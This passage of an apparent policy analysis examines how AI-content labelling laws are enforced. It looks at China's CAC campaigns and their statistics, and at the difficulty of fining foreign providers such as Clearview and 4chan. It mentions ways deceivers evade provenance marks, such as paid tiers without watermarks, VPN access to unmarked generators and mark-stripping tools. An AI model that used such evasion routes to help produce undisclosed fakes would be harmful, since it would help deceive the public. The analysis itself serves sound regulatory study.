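Regulators can summon the head of an app company because they know who that person is. Companies seem to respond. By July, Huawei's app store had added a special check on registration and labelling, according to ifeng. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists four large AI services, including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, that the CAC says have complied more strictly with the labelling rules. The CAC has an interest in reporting success, and its notices include no failure rates, so they show that companies changed their procedures but not how much unlabelled output remains.

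Companies also have commercial reasons to comply as loosely as the rules permit. OCPL found that Jimeng puts a visible watermark on free users' output but lets paying users get files without one. The rules allow this under certain conditions, such as keeping logs. Another ByteDance tool, for making short dramas, offers the same option but explains the legal requirements to the user. The April notice cited Jimeng for ineffective labelling, but Jiang does not report whether the paid tier was part of the problem.

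A deceiver who pays for a file without a visible label gets a more convincing fake but leaves a payment record and a log entry. The paid tier is therefore a poor choice for someone who expects a police investigation, though less so for someone who thinks nobody will look. Chinese users with a virtual private network can also reach ByteDance's overseas video generator, whose default output has no visible watermark.

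### People the police have found

Most of the penalties in the CAC's totals are against accounts, but the police sometimes penalise the people behind them. On 18 August 2026 they publicised 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, described in Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). In Henan Province, a man named Xue used AI to make a video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin. In Guangxi, a man named Yu faked crash videos featuring a car brand and the head of a company to gain followers. Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

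Of the people in the Chinese record, Xue and Yu most resemble the maker of the mayoral video. Each was an individual who posted a realistic fake about a real target and was identified. But the police acted because the videos spread falsehoods and damaged companies' reputations. Another man in the same set of cases had claimed that a company's genuine video was AI-made, which no labelling rule would have prevented. OCPL likewise treats the police campaigns as a crackdown on false information that supports the labelling rules without directly enforcing them. An AI label might have kept Xue out of trouble by making clear that the crash was invented, so the threat of a rumour charge may encourage people to label even where nobody enforces the labelling duty.

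### Why the totals can't measure deterrence

The 543,000 items removed by February equal about 0.4% of the 130 million videos that, according to OCPL, people upload to the Chinese internet in one day, but most of those videos contain no AI. China Daily's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that people in China made more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as a year earlier. The removals equal about one for every 3,700 of those clips. This is a somewhat better comparison, but it isn't a detection rate, because many clips had labels or never went online, and the removals may include text and pictures.

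A small share of removals is compatible with strong deterrence, because neither number includes the fakes that people decided not to make. A large count of removals is just as hard to interpret, because it depends on both how many people break the rule and how hard platforms look. Suppose people post 10 million undeclared fakes in a month and platforms catch 2% of them, or 200,000. If a campaign then deters half the deceivers and raises the detection rate to 8%, platforms remove 400,000 of the remaining 5 million. Removals have doubled although deception has halved.

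Official enforcement totals rose after the labelling rules took effect, but the increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or a broader definition of misuse. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) reports that the opening phase of the 2025 campaign, before the rules applied, removed 960,000 items and penalised 3,700 accounts. The equivalent phase in 2026 removed more than six times as many items and penalised seven times as many accounts.

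By contrast, the number of accounts penalised for impersonating public figures fell from more than 11,000 in November 2025 (Jiang, 2025, *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content*) to 3,961 a year later. Successful deterrence could explain the fall, but so could a shorter or less energetic campaign, and the CAC published too little about either campaign to tell which.

A useful measure would be the number of undeclared deceptive fakes per 10,000 posts in random samples from the same platforms before and after a campaign. Trained reviewers would have to judge the posts by the same method each time, without relying on the platforms' labels. The share of AI posts that carry a label would be a poor substitute, since it would rise if honest users labelled more of their pictures, even if deceivers changed nothing.

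The samples would have to be large. If one post in 1,000 were an undeclared fake, a sample of 10,000 posts would contain about ten, and a fall to five could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 posts, a fall from about 100 to about 50 would be convincing. Researchers would also need to compare the campaign's targets with similar content it did not target, because growth in AI content could otherwise hide a real effect.

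Even if viewers saw clearly less deceptive AI content, the cause might be faster deletion rather than fewer people trying to deceive. Telling these apart requires a sample of posts taken before moderation, which only the platforms have. The CAC's notices include no figures from such samples. OCPL points out that China also has no binding numerical standard for how much AI content platforms must detect.

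### What observers found on the platforms

Informal checks suggest that much unlabelled AI content remains online despite the campaigns. OCPL cites a researcher from the publication ChinaTalk who found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote, a large social network, in February 2026. OCPL's own check in early June, after the next campaign had begun, found many on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels. Neither check was a systematic count, so they can't show whether the problem was growing or shrinking. But the June videos were obviously AI-generated to a casual viewer, and platforms ordered to find such content should have the least trouble finding videos like these.

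Rednote reported that it dealt with more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 AI-generated fake posts. The CAC's September total for the whole country was 49,000 accounts. The national figures evidently leave out much of platforms' routine moderation, so a deceiver's real chance of losing an account may be higher than those figures indicate. Still, Rednote receives over 9 million posts a day, so the fake posts it dealt with were about one in 7,000 of all posts in those four months.

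OCPL attributes Rednote's effort partly to its business, because users come for contact with other people and automated accounts spoil that. A platform that earns its money from traffic volume has less reason to look hard for such accounts. Wu and colleagues found the same conflict of interest in their model of disclosure, and Chinese law has reduced it but not removed it.

Platforms also flag human work as AI-made. OCPL describes Rednote and Weibo users who complained that their own writing had been marked this way. Some had followed popular templates, which presumably made the text look mechanical. People who are wrongly flagged look for ways to avoid being flagged again, and the same methods work for people hiding their use of AI.

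Free and paid tools strip visible marks from AI images and video, and OCPL reports that the CAC has cracked down on these banned services. In the first half of 2026, the authorities took more than 1,300 AI-related goods off sale, according to ifeng, though the notice gives no count of those meant for removing labels. The tools were still easy to find when OCPL published its review, nearly ten months after the rules took effect.

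### Tolerable limits or easy targets

OCPL interprets this record as a system meant to keep violations within a tolerable range. On this view, regulators know they can't detect every violation and may ignore some evasion as long as fakes don't spread widely enough to damage public trust. By reminding people that the state is watching, repeated campaigns provide deterrence that the written rules cannot. The timing of removals then matters more than their number, since regulators can launch a campaign whenever a type of abuse gets out of hand.

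The campaigns may mostly punish small and careless offenders. The cooking dogs and the invented delivery riders support this, as does the July decision to summon small and medium-sized platforms that had neglected the short-video labels. An account that strips the marks from a convincing fake is less likely to be counted in the enforcement totals, because the platform may never recognise the fake.

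The sceptical reading doesn't explain every case. ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies, and the people who cloned celebrities to sell goods were not careless. The examples are also a poor sample, since the CAC chooses them to warn the public and may prefer ones that are easy to understand. The share of penalised accounts whose files had lost their marks would be more informative. A high share would mean that the campaigns were catching people who had tried to hide their use of AI.

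The two readings are compatible for much of the content. Campaigns could keep the total down by disciplining careless users and frightening people who earn money from a following, since they lose that income if their account is closed. The readings differ on determined deceivers. If the campaigns rarely catch them, the tolerable range includes the fakes that a labelling law most needs to deter. The evidence so far fits an effect on companies and probably on commercial accounts, but there is very little evidence about people who hide their use of AI well.

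### What this enforcement relies on

Chinese regulators have three advantages that regulators in the EU and California lack. The first is that China's Cybersecurity Law requires people to register with their real identity before they can post, whereas the FTC first had to find the sender in its spam cases. Registration doesn't expose everyone, since the 800,000 AI-run accounts on Rednote suggest that accounts are still available in bulk. But it does increase the risk for someone like Xue, who posted from an ordinary account.

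The CAC can also order a dozen companies to search for a type of post and delete it, without anyone proving a case in court. Platforms that miss content risk a summons or worse, while the notices include no penalty for deleting too much. A detector that wrongly flagged one video in a thousand would flag 130,000 of the 130 million uploaded each day, and platforms might well remove them to avoid punishment.

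China's most troubling enforcement advantage is that the agencies enforcing the labelling rules also control political speech. The May campaign punished accounts for posts about public policy that cited no source, and MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026) notes that it covered politics and other sensitive topics. Three weeks after the labelling rules took effect, the CAC began a campaign against posts that spread pessimism, including mockery of bosses, according to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025). In June 2026 the police punished two people for trolling a village official over "gold" earrings, according to Zheng's *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* (2026). Chinese removal totals can therefore include speech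 that other countries protect, and nobody outside the CAC can subtract that speech from the totals.

Similar powers would help an EU city deal with the mayoral video. The police could identify the account holder within hours, and the network would delete the clip as soon as an official asked. But officials could also use these powers to identify someone who had secretly filmed a candidate making a promise to a developer, and to have that genuine recording deleted, since the candidate would have every reason to call it a fake.

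## Reaching providers and users in other countries

Chinese police could find Xue, who faked the car crash, because he lived in China and posted on a Chinese platform. The freelancer who made the mayoral video might live outside the EU, receive the fee in a foreign bank account and never visit. The AI Act would still cover them, provided they could foresee that people in the EU would see the clip, but collecting a fine would be much harder.

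International lawyers distinguish three kinds of jurisdiction. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to write a rule that covers someone, and states often claim it over foreigners whose conduct has effects at home. Adjudicative jurisdiction is a court's power to hear a case against them. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel compliance or collect a penalty, and a state can mostly use it only within its own territory. A French inspector can't search an office in Texas or seize money from a bank account there unless an American authority helps. A foreigner can therefore break a labelling law and lose in court without paying the penalty.

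### What the AI Act covers abroad

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers providers who offer AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if people use their systems' output in the EU. This is broader than the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which reaches foreign companies mainly when they offer services to people in the EU or monitor them.

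Lawyers noticed early that the AI Act is not quite consistent about when it applies to AI output made abroad. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) contrasts the article with a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, under which the output must be "intended to be used" in the EU. If a studio in Brazil makes a deepfake for Brazilian viewers and a stranger reposts it in Lisbon, the article's wording covers the studio but the recital's doesn't. The Commission's guidelines take a middle position, under which coverage depends on what the studio could foresee.

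Article 2 also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who does the work. An intelligence service that fakes a video to swing a foreign election might claim this exclusion. European courts would rarely test the claim, because they could not make the service pay a fine.

A local representative gives a regulator somebody to contact and serve papers on. The Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems, and of most general-purpose models, to appoint one in the EU, but Article 50 doesn't. A foreign company that builds a video app on somebody else's model, and has only marking duties, therefore doesn't need a representative. In the early-2025 test of 50 image generators, those built on other companies' models marked their output much less often than those from companies with their own models.

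South Korea's AI Basic Act requires foreign AI businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or Korean users to appoint a domestic representative or face a fine of up to 30 million won. The thresholds exempt small apps, and a company with no Korean assets that intends to ignore the law could also ignore this requirement and its fine. Most foreign companies covered by the GDPR must likewise name an EU representative, but the investigative outlet Solomon (2025) found that the American company Clearview AI appeared to have no representative, office or assets in the Union.

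What a regulator can do therefore depends on the kind of target:

| Foreign target | What a regulator can use | How the target can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm with local assets | Fines that local courts enforce; the threat of losing the market | Years of appeals |
| Small firm without local assets | Site blocking; pressure on its customers and suppliers; charges against managers who travel | Ignoring the fine, or shutting out that country's users |
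| Anonymous operator | Removal by platforms, app stores and payment firms | New names, domains and accounts |
| State-backed campaign | Removal by platforms; public exposure; sanctions | Its own government's protection; new accounts |
| Downloadable model that no one operates | Pressure on the developer and on sites that host the files | Copies already on users' computers |

### Large firms usually pay in the end

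British regulators have recently tried to collect fines from both very large and very small foreign companies. Collecting is fairly simple if the company has assets in the UK. The regulator asks a court to confirm that the money is owed, and bailiffs can then seize and sell the assets (Ofcom, *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine*, 2026).

It rarely comes to that. Reddit, an American company, and TikTok both had a business in Britain to protect. Reddit withdrew its appeal against a £14.47 million penalty over children's data and must now pay in full (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). TikTok lost its appeal against a £12.7 million fine from the same regulator (Harris-Davison, 2026, *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine*).

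Large firms make enforcement slow and expensive. Sir Ian Cheshire, the chair of Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week, one of two lawyers against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. The companies lost that challenge to Ofcom's demands for data about content moderation, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Cheshire also said that Meta had sued Ofcom three times and was still engaging with the regulator.

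If the mayoral video came from a generator run by a company of this kind, the EU could very probably make the company mark its output. The mark would give investigators a lead to the freelancer but no way to collect a fine.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police a tool for identifying the people in them. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it roughly €100 million in total for breaking the GDPR, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. The company ignored these decisions and did not contest them.

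The French regulator fined Clearview €20 million in October 2022 and gave it two months to comply with an order or owe €100,000 a day after that. The company sent no proof that it had complied, so the regulator added €5.2 million, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million. Clearview's chief legal officer called that decision "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024).

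Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025) reported that Clearview still hadn't paid Italy's €20 million fine three years after it was imposed. The Italian regulator was still seeking the US Federal Trade Commission's help to officially notify the company. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (October 2025) reported that, according to noyb, Clearview had not paid the fines against it.

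noyb had just tried another route, a criminal complaint in Austria, where some data protection breaches are crimes. A conviction could expose Clearview's managers to prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. A manager who likes visiting Vienna has something to lose there even if the company owns nothing in Europe. Article 50 of the AI Act offers regulators no such lever against the freelancer, because it carries only fines. Prosecutors would need an election or fraud offence.

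Regulators can also put pressure on a foreign provider's customers. The Dutch regulator warned companies in the Netherlands that they may not use Clearview's services, and it can act against those that do without help from New York. A similar ban could work against a foreign provider that sells unmarked video generation to European advertising agencies, but it would do little to stop a forger who buys the same service privately.

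Clearview did contest its British fine of more than £7.5 million, imposed in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed this in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). More than four years after the fine, the two sides still disputed whether British law covered the company, let alone how to collect the money.

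Clearview says some of its work falls outside the law because its clients are foreign governments. Privacy International, a charity that intervened in the case, argues that only governments can claim such protection. If Clearview won, a private studio that made deepfakes for a foreign ministry might make a similar argument, although the AI Act has its own exclusions and a British ruling wouldn't bind EU courts.

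### 4chan and Britain's Online Safety Act

4chan, an anonymous American discussion board, has no staff, servers or assets in Britain, but many British people visit it, so the regulator Ofcom considers it subject to the UK's Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records the penalties. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the site £20,000 for ignoring two requests for information, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 it added £520,000, mostly for the lack of effective age checks for pornography, and up to £800 a day until June. If the daily penalties ran for the maximum period, the total is about £590,000.

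4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025 to stop it applying the UK's Online Safety Act to them. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because US law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from being sued in US courts. The forums had tried to use the courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The judge did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States.

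*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes remarks on how American courts treat foreign judgments. According to these remarks, the courts generally decline to enforce judgments that violate the US Constitution and are not necessarily required to enforce penal ones. Preston Byrne, who is 4chan's lawyer, presents the remarks as close to final, but they were not part of the ruling.

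The remark about penalties matters more for AI labels than the one about the Constitution. Lawyers could argue for years over whether a compulsory label on a deepfake violates free speech. But whatever the answer, a fine payable to a European state under Article 50 looks penal, so an American court would have a reason not to enforce it.

Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it couldn't recover the money. Byrne also says that Ofcom has admitted defeat, but Dawes's statement was conditional, and Ofcom says it has started work on recovering the debts of every company that missed its deadline.

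### Counting what Ofcom collected

Providers' wider record is poor on paying fines and somewhat better on changing their behaviour. By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had issued 31 fines totalling more than £7 million against 11 providers under the Online Safety Act. Two of them had paid a total of £135,000, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter from the regulator to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026).

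Ofcom has collected from 18% of the 11 providers it fined but received less than 2% of the money, which gives two rough values for the sanction probability once a regulator has identified the company responsible. Neither figure would apply to every foreign target. Ofcom started with small, risky services, most of them overseas, and expects larger firms to be more likely to pay. An anonymous forger would be harder to collect from than any of the 11, since Ofcom knew which website it was fining.

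Of the nine providers that hadn't paid their fines, four had blocked UK visitors and three were still running unchanged, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). In September 2026 a pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000 (Ofcom, 2026). Byrne claims that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them Byrne's clients. Even if that is accurate, some of the others may not have complied. Still, an unpaid fine can evidently change what some companies do, perhaps because they worry about investors, payment firms or future travel.

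Blocking British visitors solves much of Ofcom's problem with a pornography site, because the harm happens when a British child visits it. Blocking would help a labelling regulator much less. If a foreign video generator shut out everyone in the EU, somebody elsewhere could still use it to make the mayoral video and post it on a social network used in the EU.

### Resistance from the United States

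American officials have also opposed some foreign digital rules. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, warned American technology companies against complying with Britain's Online Safety Act. According to *4chan fined $26K for refusing to assess risks*, he argued that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government could break US consumer law. A few months earlier, Italy had been asking the commission for help with Clearview.

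Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would go further by stripping foreign regulators of their immunity, so that Americans who receive their orders could sue them in federal court, according to Byrne, who campaigns for the GRANITE Act. If either had been law in September, Contreras would have had much less reason to dismiss 4chan's case. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although their sponsors could introduce them again.

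Labelling rules may provoke less hostility than rules on removing content. Ferguson objected to censorship, and a label leaves the content online. California has its own labelling law, and the AI Labeling Act in the Senate would create federal duties much like Europe's. An American provider that fought Article 50 as foreign interference would have to explain why it accepted nearly the same duty from California. Fining an individual for a political deepfake would be more contentious, because American courts strongly protect political speech, including some false speech.

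### Going through intermediaries

If a regulator can't reach the offender, it can try the companies the offender depends on. Under the Online Safety Act, a British court can order payment services, advertisers or internet providers to stop serving a site or block access to it. Authorities elsewhere put similar pressure on app stores. Chinese regulators, for example, had unlabelled apps removed.

In its letter, Ofcom asks Parliament to fix gaps in these powers. A court can make such an order only while the service is breaking the law, so failing to pay a fine isn't enough. A site that has blocked British users is no longer in breach, yet it could reopen to them at any moment. Ofcom also wants Parliament to make clear that an order can be extended to mirror sites, which carry the same content at a new address, without returning to court. A judge has to approve each order, and Ofcom concedes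 that the process isn't especially quick, so it would be of little use against a clip posted ten days before an election.

The clearest example is a forum that encouraged suicide, which blocked most British visitors in 2026. Ofcom then said it could take no further legal action, although people could still get in with a virtual private network (VPN), software that makes a user appear to be in another country (Bennett, 2026, *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*).

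"Nudify" services, which make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs, have been harder to reach than 4chan because many of them hide who runs them. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024 and said the following year that ten had gone offline or were no longer accessible in California. That is a respectable result given that some operators were abroad and others unidentified, but some of the ten sites may still run elsewhere. In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline, a Hong Kong company that had repeatedly evaded Meta's checks to advertise nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram. The company could buy new advertisements from new accounts faster than Meta could remove the old ones. Meta sued in Hong Kong, which avoided the problem of enforcing a judgment across a border.

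Regulators can more easily investigate a nudify function that belongs to a large service. Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom did not know what Grok, the chatbot on X, had done with nudification until Ofcom began an investigation. The operator of an anonymous website has no comparable reason to answer a regulator's questions.

Indirect enforcement also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Blocking 4chan would cut British readers off from every lawful conversation on it. The threat of regulation can have the same effect without a court order. According to Tsai's blog, the image-hosting site Imgur shut out British users over age verification in 2025. Fast, automated blocking can also block the wrong address. In October 2024 Italy's anti-piracy system, which requires internet providers to act within 30 minutes, blocked an address that Google Drive used for downloads, and people across the country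 lost access to their own files for hours.

Closing a whole service to enforce a labelling rule would be especially hard to justify, since most of what an unmarked video generator produces is harmless. It would be better to act through large social networks, which have local assets and can remove a single clip. But they have to recognise the clip first, and they often fail to.

### ByteDance's Seedance 2.0

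ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026. It was available only in mainland China during the test period, but people abroad immediately wanted access. Lu reported in *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 goes viral as foreign users seek access* that some sellers claimed to have made more than $8,000 in two days by selling accounts and usage credits for the Chinese apps that offered it.

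The company soon opened the model to customers overseas. OCPL reports that the overseas service gives output without a watermark by default, doesn't have to follow Chinese rules and remains reachable from China through a VPN. A user in China could therefore make an unmarked video with a Chinese company's tool and post it on Douyin. The user would still break the law by not declaring that it was AI-generated, but the provider's part of the labelling system would no longer apply.

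ByteDance gives a different account. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) says the company's video editor adds visible watermarks and C2PA metadata to AI-generated content, and that an invisible watermark helps ByteDance identify Seedance videos even after someone alters them. CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) likewise reports visible watermarks and C2PA records in the overseas version for developers.

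These accounts may describe different products or different dates. CapCut and CnTechPost wrote theirs in April 2026, about two months before OCPL, and default settings can change quickly. OCPL's description may also refer only to visible watermarks. Rijsbosch and colleagues found in September 2026 that files from CapCut carried a C2PA record, though they don't say whether Seedance made the files. Most likely, the overseas files carry some machine-readable mark, while the visible watermark depends on the product. Making a clip with each service could settle the question.

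The missing visible watermark wouldn't break EU law, which makes visible labels the deployer's responsibility. ByteDance extended Seedance in CapCut to Europe on 28 March, so it is a provider on the EU market and must put machine-readable marks in the output. Because the service was on the market before August, ByteDance had until 2 December 2026 to add them. It could hardly ignore a European fine, given what TikTok earns there.

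China's mandatory standard specifies its own metadata, so a Chinese platform that checks only for that metadata could miss a C2PA record from the overseas version. ByteDance's invisible watermark would help only platforms that have its detector.

The strongest obstacle to the mayoral forger might be a restriction that no labelling law required. At launch, CapCut stopped users from making Seedance videos from images containing real faces, which is what the forger did with the candidate's photographs. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*, disputes with Disney, Netflix and other studios over viral clips had delayed the international launch, and ByteDance's cloud division introduced safeguards to avoid further legal trouble. Lawsuits by film studios, which have the money to bring them, may have done more here than any regulator. However, CapCut described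 the limit as part of its initial rollout, so it may not last.

### Do large markets set the rules for everybody?

Regulators who can't collect fines abroad may still influence foreign products if their market is large. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect." A company that must meet a strict European rule often finds it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere than to maintain two versions of its product. If this happened with AI marks, a forger in Brazil or Texas would get marked output because of a law that doesn't apply there.

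The evidence is mixed and seems to vary by type of content. The largest providers of image tools were adding marks before Article 50 applied, so the law can't be the only cause, but it makes stopping much less attractive. Anthropic marks text output worldwide, while OpenAI said it would mark text and code only for the EU.

The downsides for users and the resulting effect on demand could explain the split. A hidden mark in a picture has almost no downside for users, but a mark in text could expose the many people who use a chatbot for work they present as their own. In a survey, some ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its output and a rival didn't. A company that could lose business this way has good reason to maintain two versions.

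Marking by region is also easy to evade. If OpenAI marks text based on a user's apparent location, a European forger can use a VPN to get unmarked text, as Chinese users do to reach Seedance. Someone in Texas who writes fake news stories for European readers would get unmarked text even without one. Article 2 covers providers whose output people use in the Union, so a regulator might argue that OpenAI should mark that text as well. But OpenAI could not tell in advance which answers will end up in Europe, so it would have to mark all of them to be sure of covering those.

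The size of the European market gives the EU no leverage over a provider that doesn't sell there or doesn't care about being blocked. Such a provider may gain customers as its larger rivals start marking all their output. The Brussels effect is therefore most likely to help catch forgers who use a well-known tool without thinking about marks.

### Common standards and requests for evidence

OCPL concludes that closing the gap would probably require international coordination on provenance standards, because people make and share AI content across borders. Some coordination has happened without governments. Google's detector already reads SynthID watermarks from American companies and South Korea's Kakao, and C2PA records travel with files regardless of country.

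A shared standard is attractive because it doesn't require enforcement abroad. If Chinese and European platforms could read each other's marks, each could label foreign files as they arrived. OCPL finds the existing standards incomplete for this purpose because neither China's standard nor the EU's code sets a minimum accuracy for detecting AI content, and C2PA covers only marking. Common standards also don't help with the hardest cases, in which a model adds no mark.

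Tracing a foreign forger requires governments to cooperate directly. Under China's rules, for example, a number in the file's metadata leads to a provider's log, but the log is in China, so a European prosecutor would have to ask the Chinese authorities for it. The formal system for such requests is mutual legal assistance, in which one state's authorities gather evidence for another's under a treaty. The process is slow, and when the European Commission proposed new rules on electronic evidence, it estimated that a request took ten months on average.

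The resulting EU regulation lets a judge or prosecutor in one member state order an online service that operates in the Union to hand over data directly, normally within ten days. The regulation applies to criminal proceedings, as mutual assistance treaties mostly do. States also commonly refuse to help unless the conduct is a crime in both countries. A missing AI label is an administrative breach in the EU and not an offence in many other places, so investigators looking for the freelancer would be more likely to get help if their request cited election fraud and left out the label.
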